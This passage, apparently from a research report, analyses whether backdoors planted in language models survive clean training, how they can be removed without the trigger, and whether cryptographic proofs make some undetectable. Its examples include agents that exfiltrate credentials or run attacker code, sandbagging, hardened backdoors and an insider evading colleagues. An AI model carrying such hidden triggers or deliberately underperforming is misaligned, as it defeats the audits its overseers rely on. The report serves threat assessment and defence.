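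Several other experiments found planted behaviours easy to remove. Price and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors triggered by future events. *ContextBench* (2025) includes one such backdoor, which makes a model produce a hostile phrase when its prompt refers to events after a certain date. Price's team found that ordinary safety training worked better on these backdoors than on ones with simple triggers. The experimenters who worked on Llama also trained the backdoor out of one of Price's models with little loss of ability. Perhaps a trigger with no fixed wording overlaps more with ordinary text, so training on clean examples weakens it more. A 2026 blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* reports that very small models acquired and lost a backdoor almost instantly.

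In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the planted behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Early versions of the models lost it after fine-tuning on almost anything, including unrelated data. A further training stage designed to harden the behaviour made it considerably more durable. A backdoor may therefore be quite fragile if nobody has tried to make it durable, but that is little evidence about backdoors whose makers expected the model to be retrained.

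### Clean training on top of a poisoned model

Researchers have recently moved from testing hostile phrases to testing AI agents, which act on a computer for their users. Zhan and colleagues considered a supplier who sells a backdoored model to an unsuspecting developer. They gave three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models a backdoor that made the agent send secret credentials to an attacker. Before any further training, the backdoor worked in every triggered test. They then trained the models as an honest developer might, with 3,000 rounds of fine-tuning on successful programming work, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving programming tasks. Each percentage is the share of 100 triggered situations in which the agent produced the malicious command.

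| Model size (parameters) | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Most of the weakening of the backdoor came from ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed very little. In a second test, with the trigger early in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues cannot explain the rise, and with only 100 trials it could be chance. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model further but did not eliminate it.

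A drop from 100% to 7% sounds like a success, and against an accidental fault it would be. An attacker who can place the trigger in front of the agent repeatedly doesn't need a high rate. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance, ten attempts succeed at least once about half the time, since 1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.52. The hardened backdoors in the last column are more worrying still. For these, the researchers trained the model further before handing it over, specifically to help the backdoor survive, without seeing the developer's own training data. (For some artificial networks, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* goes further and proves that a backdoor can survive any amount of such retraining.)

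An outsider who only puts text on the web has less control. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this kind of attack from start to finish. They trained Qwen models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned the models into agents by fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's machine. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt containing the trigger and counted the prompts on which it issued the command at least once.

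When the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that might occur naturally on the target's computers, the figure was 92.7% for the largest model (4 billion parameters), 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest (0.6 billion). A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model. Backdoors with triggers that resemble ordinary text are therefore not always easier to remove, though Price's results would fit the idea that they are. Models trained only on clean data never issued the command. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

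The clean fine-tuning failed to remove this backdoor and also made its payload appear more often. The payload rarely appeared immediately after pre-training because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, which the fine-tuning taught them. An auditor who tested only the pre-trained model, by talking to it as users later would, could easily have missed the backdoor.

These results also have limits. Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% figure by allowing 32 attempts and using the more durable of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the other way, the same trigger still worked on only 3.2% of prompts. When they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, a backdoor triggered by a rare string survived on only 1.4% of prompts, though they tested this in a single training run. Other researchers have planted a simpler backdoor with 250 documents. The payload was always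 a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether a more flexible behaviour would last as well.

They expect leading models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but this extrapolates a long way from three small model sizes. In the credentials experiment, the 30-billion-parameter model kept less of its ordinary backdoor than the 7-billion-parameter one, and the Llama experiments gave weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better. *Sleeper Agents* remains the main evidence that size helps a backdoor survive safety training, but its models are now several generations old.

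An attacker may also plant a backdoor later, during post-training, when a developer would normally hope to remove unwanted behaviour. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a report on supply-chain attacks at this stage, warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A backdoor added then has less training left to survive, and one that an insider adds at the very end may have none.

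The experiments support the premise that later training does not *reliably* remove a planted behaviour, but they do not show that backdoors usually survive. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* compares a wide range of agent backdoors and reports outcomes from complete erasure through partial survival to full persistence. There is also little evidence from real attacks. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed the public record up to August 2026 and found laboratory demonstrations of each part of an attack in which a dormant implant causes widespread destruction, but no documented case of the complete attack.

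### Removal without knowing the trigger

Ordinary safety training has trouble removing backdoors because its examples lack the trigger. Some newer methods try to avoid this problem by working on the model's internal activity, which any trigger must change to produce the planted behaviour. A defender can therefore search for an internal change that makes the model misbehave, instead of the trigger text, and then train the model to behave well despite that change.

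In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to prefer harmless answers while disturbing the activity in four of its layers. At each step, they chose a disturbance of limited size that pushed the model towards harmful answers. They tried the method on five backdoored models, each of which obeyed harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword. A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores being safer.

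Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, did little to weaken most of the five backdoors and strengthened one of them. On one model, it raised the score with the trigger present only from −12.9 to −8.7, whereas adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. Without the trigger, the same model scored about 4.3. Latent adversarial training did least well on another model, which scored 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it. The trigger keyword still clearly changed these models' answers, so it is fairer to call the backdoors greatly weakened than removed. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

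In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed that the trigger in six backdoored models shifted internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. Their method therefore searches for a single shift that produces unwanted behaviour across many prompts, trains the model to behave safely under that shift, and repeats both steps. In seven models with backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, GPT-4 judged that the attack worked on 76% to 95% of test prompts before this training and 0% to 7.5% afterwards. BEEAR took about six minutes, while a rival method that searched for trigger text took more than ten hours on the same machines. When the rival method searched the wrong part of the prompt, one backdoor still worked on more than 70% of prompts.

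The eighth model was a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor, built on an open model from the French company Mistral. With the 2024 trigger present, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before the treatment and on none afterwards. Because 17 tasks is a small sample, the true rate after treatment could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent trials). The defenders also had an unusual advantage, because they took their examples of unwanted behaviour from the same collection of unsafe code they had used to plant the backdoor.

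Both methods can be used without knowing the trigger, but they require at least a vague idea of the payload. For the seven models with harmful answers, Zeng and colleagues specified only the word "Sure" as an "unwanted" response. But they acknowledge that their method may fail when the attacker's aim, such as getting a model to produce particular web addresses, is far from anything the defender has listed. A secret loyalty could be even harder to cover, since the defender would have to describe favouritism that may look like ordinary advice.

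### Knowing whether it worked

In all of these experiments, the researchers checked the result by entering the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Zeng and colleagues stopped training when the model's general helpfulness score levelled off, because a real defender would have no direct way to watch the backdoor weaken. That is a sensible place to stop, but a steady helpfulness score is not evidence that the backdoor has gone.

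The defender is therefore relying on a success rate measured on other people's backdoors, which is open to the same doubts as a detector's catch rate. An insider who knew the treatment was routine could test backdoors against it on a private copy and keep only one that survived. Treating every model before release, as Zeng and colleagues suggest, would still be worthwhile against attackers who had not prepared for it.

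Even if a defender finds the trigger and the model stops responding to it, the backdoor can remain. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, planting a backdoor also creates alternative triggers, which can look quite different from the original but set off the same behaviour. They also found that defences that neutralise the original trigger often leave the alternatives working.

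## Can a backdoor be proved undetectable?

A proof can cover every detector, including those that nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments can show only that particular detectors missed particular backdoors. Cryptographers have long written such proofs about ciphers and signatures, and in 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir applied the method to machine learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their results are the starting point for the third premise, that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who can read the weights.

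In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans. The model does well on all the bank's test cases, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few insignificant digits of any application so that the model approves it, and it sells this service to applicants. The trigger is a slight change to an input, and the payload is whatever answer the company wants.

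### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures, one honest and one tampered. Training involves chance, so running the honest procedure many times produces many different models, some more probable than others. The tampered procedure also produces a range of models, each with its own key. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose a procedure, runs it once and hands the finished model to an auditor, who applies a test. The test's advantage is

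advantage = | P(alarm, if the model is tampered) − P(alarm, if the model is honest) |

A test's advantage is the difference between its catch rate and its false alarm rate. The advantage is 0 for a test that is no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n that the attacker can increase, for example by using longer keys. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n, so 1/2^n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not. The definition only describes what happens as n grows, so it does not specify how large n must be to prevent detection by a particular computer.

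If a test has only a negligible advantage over guessing, a clean result is almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor. But undetectability is relative to the training procedure that counts as honest. A tampered model can look very strange and still be undetectable if honest models look just as strange.

The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in what the test may examine. In the white-box version, according to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the test receives both the weights and the training data. That is more access than auditors of finished models usually have, and a backdoor that meets this definition stays hidden even from someone who reads every training example.

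Both versions are computational, because they limit the test's running time. Statistical undetectability requires the honest and tampered procedures to produce distributions of models so similar that no test could tell them apart much better than chance, even with unlimited computing power. The difference is usually measured by the total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage any test could achieve. A better algorithm, which might one day expose a computationally undetectable backdoor, could not expose a statistically undetectable one, because the weights do not contain enough evidence.

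### A backdoor that needs a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues built their black-box backdoor from digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The signer keeps a signing key private and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but nobody can feasibly sign a new message without the signing key.

The attacker takes any trained model and adds a signature check that runs alongside it. The output is exactly what the original model would have produced unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case the attacker chooses the output.

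If an auditor found an input on which the original and backdoored models gave different answers, that input would have to contain a valid signature, so the auditor would have forged one. Any efficient method for finding such inputs could therefore be used to forge signatures efficiently, which is impossible if the signature scheme is secure. The argument applies however the auditor searches, whether by random sampling, automated agents or a method nobody has thought of.

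This considerably strengthens the case against black-box testing. Counting the possible inputs, as Dijkstra did, shows that an auditor can't try them all, but a clever auditor might still guess where to look. Clever guessing won't find the trigger for a signature backdoor, and neither will reading the weights, because they contain only the verification key. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography would be insecure if they didn't.

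Reading the weights can still reveal that the model has a backdoor. A loan model does not need a signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone who examined the network might recognise one. They did not try to disguise the check, though they think an attacker sometimes could. An auditor with white-box access might therefore reject the model without learning any trigger.

The signatures also stop others from copying the trigger. A rival who saw a hundred altered applications succeed still couldn't trigger the backdoor with a new one, because each signature is valid for only one message. The paper calls this property non-replicability.

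### A network that retraining cannot change

The signature check would usually survive if a client retrained the model a little instead of examining it. Clean examples don't contain valid signatures, so the check never affects the output during retraining, and the gradient for the check's weights is zero.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a much more general theorem. Anyone can convert a neural network into another that gives the same output for every input but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper, with enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight never affects the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of such a change, which here is always zero. The weights therefore never change, whatever the client trains the model to do and for however long.

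This is less of a practical threat than it sounds. A client whose model learned nothing from any amount of fine-tuning would soon suspect a problem. The theorem also covers only gradient descent, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives if the client changes the weights in some other way. The paper leaves open whether its white-box backdoors can be made to survive retraining.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

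The white-box backdoor applies to a much narrower class of models. In a method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, the first layer of the network is random and only the last layer learns. For an input x consisting of d numbers, the network computes

h(x) = sign[ w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)) ]

Each g is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and each b is a random number between 0 and 1. The expression g·x means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Training determines only the w's. The sign of the total gives the decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

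A dishonest trainer has a secret key k, which is a list of d numbers. The trainer draws the g's from a different distribution, in which g·k is always extremely close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, so the total changes sign and the decision flips.

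Plotted as points in space, the honest g's form a round cloud, while the tampered ones lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knew the direction of k could look along the layers and see them immediately. The tampered points look normal from nearly every other direction, and a space of hundreds of dimensions has far too many directions to try.

To show that no cleverer method works either, Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which each y is a list of d normally distributed random numbers. Either every z is simply a random number between 0 and 1, or

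z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must determine which kind of pairs these are. The layered g's are the y's whose z is close to one half, and the key k is γ times s. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, relies on such lattice problems being hard.

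The proof that the backdoor is undetectable works by contradiction. Suppose an efficient audit could tell the backdoored networks from clean ones. Someone with a collection of g's of unknown origin could use them as a first layer, train the last layer in the normal way, and run the audit on the result to learn whether the g's were layered. If the lattice problems are hard, learning this is infeasible, so no such audit can exist. The paper gives a similar construction for random networks with another common type of unit (ReLU), based on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis.

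The trainer in this attack uses the client's own data and follows the prescribed training algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. A client could choose all the data, demand a mathematical proof that the algorithm ran correctly and inspect the random numbers afterwards, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client would need assurance about how the trainer generated the random numbers.

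The attack has serious weaknesses, though. The trigger is the same addition every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the key gives its owner no special power. An outsider who has never seen it can efficiently find changes to the input that mislead the network even more effectively. (They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.)

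Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the 2022 white-box results cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The proof needs that distribution because it defines exactly what a first layer without a backdoor looks like. Ordinary training changes the weights in every layer, so a trained network has no known distribution to be compared against. Choudhary and colleagues instead work with already trained image classifiers, as do Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the evidence for Eggen and colleagues' backdoor is that it withstood several existing defences, which is much weaker than a proof about all defences.

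### Obfuscated models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks trained by any method. They used obfuscation, which makes a program's code unintelligible without changing its behavior. A company might obfuscate its models for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The form they used, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

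In this scheme, an honest company trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest company does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. The backdoored circuit behaves differently from the honest one when the trigger is present, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly and the proof uses an intermediate circuit.

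The backdoored circuit feeds part of each input into a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a string twice as long that looks random. It then compares the result with a stored string, which the attacker made from a secret seed that serves as the trigger. The intermediate circuit is identical except that its stored string is truly random. If seeds have 128 bits, there are 2^128 seeds but 2^256 possible stored strings, so the chance that some seed produces the stored one is at most 1 in 2^128. The intermediate circuit's comparison therefore almost certainly fails for every input, and the circuit gives the same outputs as the honest one.

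The obfuscation guarantee means that no efficient test can tell the obfuscated honest circuit from the obfuscated intermediate one. No efficient test can tell the intermediate circuit from the backdoored one either, because that would mean distinguishing a pseudorandom string from a random one. An auditor therefore cannot tell an honest model from a backdoored one. For classifiers, Kalavasis and colleagues add a digital signature so that observers can't copy the trigger.

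Proving a backdoor undetectable in a language model requires a further assumption, because a sentence lacks the insignificant digits that can hide a trigger in a number. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, a way to hide a message in a prompt without changing what the prompt appears to mean. They give only a simple illustration of such a function. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden message switches between them. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how to stop observers from copying this trigger.

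This guarantee depends on honest developers obfuscating their models too, because the theorem makes a backdoored model indistinguishable from an *obfuscated* honest one. As long as other companies release ordinary networks, an obfuscated network would stand out, and a buyer could refuse it. Indistinguishability obfuscation also remains impractical, as Choudhary and colleagues note, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The result would matter much more if obfuscation became practical and companies adopted it to protect their secrets, because an auditor's white-box access would then lose much of its value.

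### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot expose

With unlimited computing power, an auditor could in principle break the cryptography that hides all of these backdoors. The paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes backdoors that would survive even this. It covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
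- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences beyond set limits, so that similar inputs to these layers give similar outputs and dissimilar inputs give dissimilar ones.
- Inputs consist of whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels from 0 to 255.

This backdoor lets the trainer make a large change to the input while leaving the output almost the same, whereas in the loan example a tiny change to the input reverses the output. This could be useful to someone who wanted an image-matching system to treat two different pictures as the same picture.

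The trainer's secret is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, which the first-layer matrix A maps almost exactly to zero. Adding z to any input x therefore makes hardly any difference after the first layer, since

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers then turn these nearly equal values into nearly equal outputs. An honest trainer draws A at random, whereas a dishonest one chooses z first and then draws A to fit it.

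Bogdanov and colleagues prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. If a network compresses a million inputs (n) to a thousand numbers (m), √(m/n) is about 0.03. If that were the exact distance, a test that raised a false alarm on 5% of honest models could catch at most about 8% of backdoored ones, however long it ran. If a model had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a backdoor, a clean result would reduce that chance only to about 1 in 103.

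A distance of 0.03 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an auditor can detect the difference. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a quick test that adds up the squares of all the numbers in the matrix, because the total tends to be very slightly lower when the trainer has planted a z. The test has an advantage of about √(m/n), which is almost no use to an auditor with a single model. But an auditor who held thousands of models that one trainer had separately backdoored could combine these faint signals and expose the practice.

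### What the trainer knows

Honest models contain the same exploitable inputs. A rough count shows why. There are 2^n possible lists z. In a random matrix, the chance that a particular z shrinks one of the m results to a small fraction κ of its usual size is roughly κ, so the chance that it shrinks all of them is about κ^m. The expected number of lists that do this is therefore about

2^n × κ^m

which is greater than 1 when κ is above 2^(−n/m). With a million inputs and a thousand results, an honestly drawn matrix should thus contain lists that shrink every result to about 1/2^1000 of its usual size. The honest trainer just doesn't know what they are.

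An honest and a dishonest trainer could even deliver exactly the same weights. The trainers would differ in what they know, which no inspection of the model can reveal. Only the trainer could settle the matter, by producing z. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a company could use this legitimately, by planting a z in its own model and later revealing it to prove that it trained the model.

They do need a cryptographic assumption to show that nobody else can find such a list. If standard lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can find a pair of different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those the trainer can produce. The paper defines the strength of the backdoor as the smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the trainer gets by adding z. The strength is at least of order

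2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × distortion)

where the distortion measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch differences. In the million-input example, 2^1000 is about 10^301 and √(nm) is only about 32,000. Distortion multiplies from layer to layer, but even 32 layers with a distortion of 100 each would contribute only a factor of 10^64. The trainer's power over everyone else would still be astronomically large.

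An efficient way to solve the lattice problems could make the random-feature backdoor detectable. The backdoor from Bogdanov and colleagues would stay just as hard to detect, but knowing it would no longer give an attacker an advantage, because anyone could find exploitable inputs in both honest and backdoored models.

The experiments are less conclusive than the theorems. In one, the researchers planted lists in matrices that compressed 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30. The planted lists gave results of around 10^−10, while the best lists that three search methods could find gave 0.03. But by the count above, an honest matrix that compresses 100 numbers to 10 should contain lists that shrink the results only to about a thousandth of their usual size. The statistical guarantee therefore does not cover a planted list that gives 10^−10. Bogdanov and colleagues recognise this and think that no efficient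 test could tell such matrices from honest ones, but they have not proved it.

They also trained a working network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier used to identify the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy. A purely linear model reaches at most about 84%, so a network that meets the constraints can still learn something useful. Adding the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot changed the network's output much less than replacing the picture with one of another boot. However, the first layer compressed 784 pixels only to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is far too large to guarantee much. The paper leaves the actual distance for future work.

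These proofs are enough for the third premise, which requires only that some undetectable backdoors exist. They do not establish whether an insider could plant one in a real language model, because the white-box proofs hold only for networks that do not resemble the models companies now release.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues reached their impossibility result without cryptography. They considered a weaker attacker, who can replace some of the training examples but cannot control the training itself. A detector must decide whether a model's training data were clean or poisoned. Its error rate is the average of its false positive and false negative rates, so guessing gives 50%.

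Pichler and colleagues compare detectors with increasing amounts of information. One has only the model and some clean examples, another has the full training set, and a third also knows the exact distribution of clean data. A detector can ignore extra information, so whatever is impossible for a well-informed detector is also impossible for a less informed one. They prove their theorem for a detector that has the training set and knows the clean distribution, but doesn't know how the attacker poisons the data. The theorem therefore also covers a detector that has only the finished model.

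Let |X| be the number of different values that a training example could take. To keep its error rate below α against every possible attack, a detector needs a training set of at least about

N ≈ √( β × |X| × ln(1/(2α)) )

examples, where β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. For an error rate of 10% and a β of 0.001, this comes to more than 100,000 examples for a table of heart-disease records. For MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, it comes to more than 10^942. If examples can take infinitely many values, no finite training set is large enough, and some attack reduces the detector to guessing.

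The square root appears for the same reason as in the puzzle about shared birthdays. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a huge number of values, and the attacker draws poisoned examples from a small, random subset of those values. The poisoned set looks exactly like a clean one until some value repeats, and repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the subset's size.

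In this theorem, unlike the cryptographic ones, the attack may depend on the detector. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a single attack can defeat every efficient test, whereas Pichler and colleagues show that for every detector there is some attack that defeats it. The attacker therefore has to know or guess which detector the defender will use. An insider is more likely to know this than someone who plants poisoned text on the web.

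Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which the detector examines the data from a single fixed direction. An attacker who knew the direction poisoned about half of 150 examples without changing how they looked from that direction. This moved the classifier's boundary, but the detector's statistical test found nothing unusual.

The theorem also allows clean data to have any distribution, including ones unlike real photographs or handwriting. The figure of 10^942 therefore exaggerates the difficulty of finding an ordinary backdoor in an ordinary image model. Pichler and colleagues complain that researchers often present detectors as universal without stating which attacks or data they assume, and that almost all evaluations leave out the false positive rate on clean models. They recommend designing detectors on the assumption that attackers will adapt to them.

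## Do the proofs apply to a language model tampered with by an insider?

An attacker can add the signature backdoor to any model, so the proof that black-box testing cannot feasibly find its trigger also applies to language models. The proofs about auditors who can read the weights are much narrower. They matter for the fourth premise, that an insider could plant an undetectable or effectively undetectable backdoor in a language model.

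### Three white-box proofs and a real model

| Backdoor | Networks that the proof covers | What the key does | How a released language model differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered random features | One random layer, with one trained layer on top | Reverses a yes-or-no decision through a small change to the input | Training changes all of its many layers |
| Secret list in the first layer | Deep networks whose first layer is random and never changes | Makes two different inputs give nearly the same output | Training changes the first layer too |
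| Obfuscated network | Any network, if honest developers also obfuscate theirs | Sets a classifier's answer, or switches to a second language model | Developers don't obfuscate their models |

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose first layer is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. Training adjusts this table along with the rest of the network, which would disturb any pattern an insider had hidden in the random starting values.

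Text meets one of the three conditions that Bogdanov and colleagues set, since a computer stores a prompt as a sequence of whole numbers from a limited range. But their trigger adds 1 to some of the input numbers and subtracts 1 from the others. An image changed this way is still a picture, but a prompt becomes a string of unrelated words because its numbers stand for tokens. Language models also fail to meet the condition that similar inputs give similar outputs and dissimilar inputs give dissimilar ones. Adding "not" can reverse an answer, and two very different wordings of a question often get the same answer.

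The payloads differ as well. To approve a loan, a backdoor only has to reverse the sign of one number, but a backdoor in a language model may have to write a working program with a concealed security hole, as Wang and Mannby's model did, or carry out a series of commands on someone's computer. A model has to learn how to do such things, and neither proof about random layers shows that this learning would leave no trace in the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid the problem by putting a whole malicious model beside the honest one and obfuscating both.

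Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an outsider can do better than the random-feature backdoor without the key, so the backdoor may not be worth planting even in the networks it covers. The proof that it is undetectable still holds, but a bank using such a model would be about as exposed if the trainer had been honest. Similarly, an insider at an AI developer would gain little from a key that unlocked only what outsiders can already get with clever prompts.

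The random-feature backdoor and the one from Bogdanov and colleagues both rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. Anthropic published new results on these problems on 30 November 2026. The main result is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which have special algebraic properties. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the algorithm helps only when these lattices are far larger than those in current use. The backdoor proofs do not rely on that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices and strengthened the theoretical case for their security.

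### An insider has colleagues

The attacker in these proofs works alone and hands over a finished model. An insider shares code, data and computers with other people, who may notice signs of tampering that aren't visible in the weights.

In the random-feature attack, for example, a colleague might detect the tampering without solving a lattice problem. The finished random numbers look normal, but the program that generates them has to draw them from the layered distribution, and a colleague who read the code might ask why. If the developer records the seed its software uses to generate random numbers, a colleague could also rerun the approved program and find that its numbers differ from those in the model.

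An insider who adds a backdoor while preparing the final weights for release is less likely to be caught by code review, and no later training will overwrite the backdoor. But colleagues who followed the training run must believe that it produced the altered file, and they may have saved copies of the weights from shortly before the change.

### Obfuscation would be hard to miss

The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues covers deep networks trained by any method, but developers would probably notice the computing cost if an insider used its method to plant a provably undetectable backdoor in a language model. The method converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, then obfuscates the circuit. Multiplying two of the numbers inside a language model takes hundreds of gates, and a model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token, so the circuit would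 need tens of trillions of gates to produce one token, even before obfuscation made it much larger. Developers watch their computing bills closely and would soon investigate a model that had become hundreds of times more expensive to run.

The insider's colleagues would also have trouble working with a network that imitates an obfuscated circuit. Developers routinely fine-tune, compress and study their models, and most of their tools for doing so would probably fail on such a network.

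An insider could avoid most of the extra computation by obfuscating only the small part of the model that checks for the trigger. But untampered models contain no obfuscated part, so the proof would no longer apply and the unintelligible block would stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether less rigorous kinds of obfuscation could make their attack practical.

### Why the proofs still matter

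If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can reliably rule out backdoors in every kind of neural network, because the proofs provide exceptions. To certify language models, someone would need to find a property that trained transformers have and the networks in the proofs lack, and then prove that this property makes every backdoor detectable.

The same reasoning limits other certificates. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* points out that an undetectable backdoor for this method would produce a classifier that looks just like the robust ones, even though a small change to any input could fool it. No efficient test of the finished classifier could certify that it was robust.

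Since 2022, researchers have also been extending the constructions to more ordinary networks. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their proof for deep networks extends to other kinds of random first layer, and Choudhary and colleagues have a computational proof for already trained image classifiers. A proof for trained transformers may follow, but four years of progress on simpler networks is weak evidence that it will.

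An insider doesn't need a proof that the backdoor will pass every efficient test, including ones nobody has built, because it only has to pass the few that the developer uses. A proof would mainly protect the insider against detectors that researchers invent later. Developers can keep old weights for years, so a better check in 2028 may find a backdoor that passes every check today, and investigators could then trace who had worked on the model. That risk might deter some insiders, but finding the backdoor later would not help anyone it had already harmed.

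The first part of the fourth premise, that an insider could plant a provably undetectable backdoor, therefore holds for black-box auditors, but nobody has shown that it holds for auditors who can read a language model's weights. Whether an insider could evade those auditors in practice depends on how good the available detectors are, which we can't determine from cryptography.

### A game with a random trigger

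An auditor usually has to judge a model without knowing which input might be the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task, which is to watch the model in use and decide whether one particular input is the trigger. They also weakened the attacker, who has to plant a backdoor for a trigger picked at random. Their game, for models that answer yes or no, has four steps:

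1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the population from which inputs come.
2. Someone draws a trigger at random from that population.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of the population.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which. The defender can read the weights.

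The trigger has to be random because two models that differ on a single input are each an altered version of the other. If the attacker could choose both models and the trigger, the defender might have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

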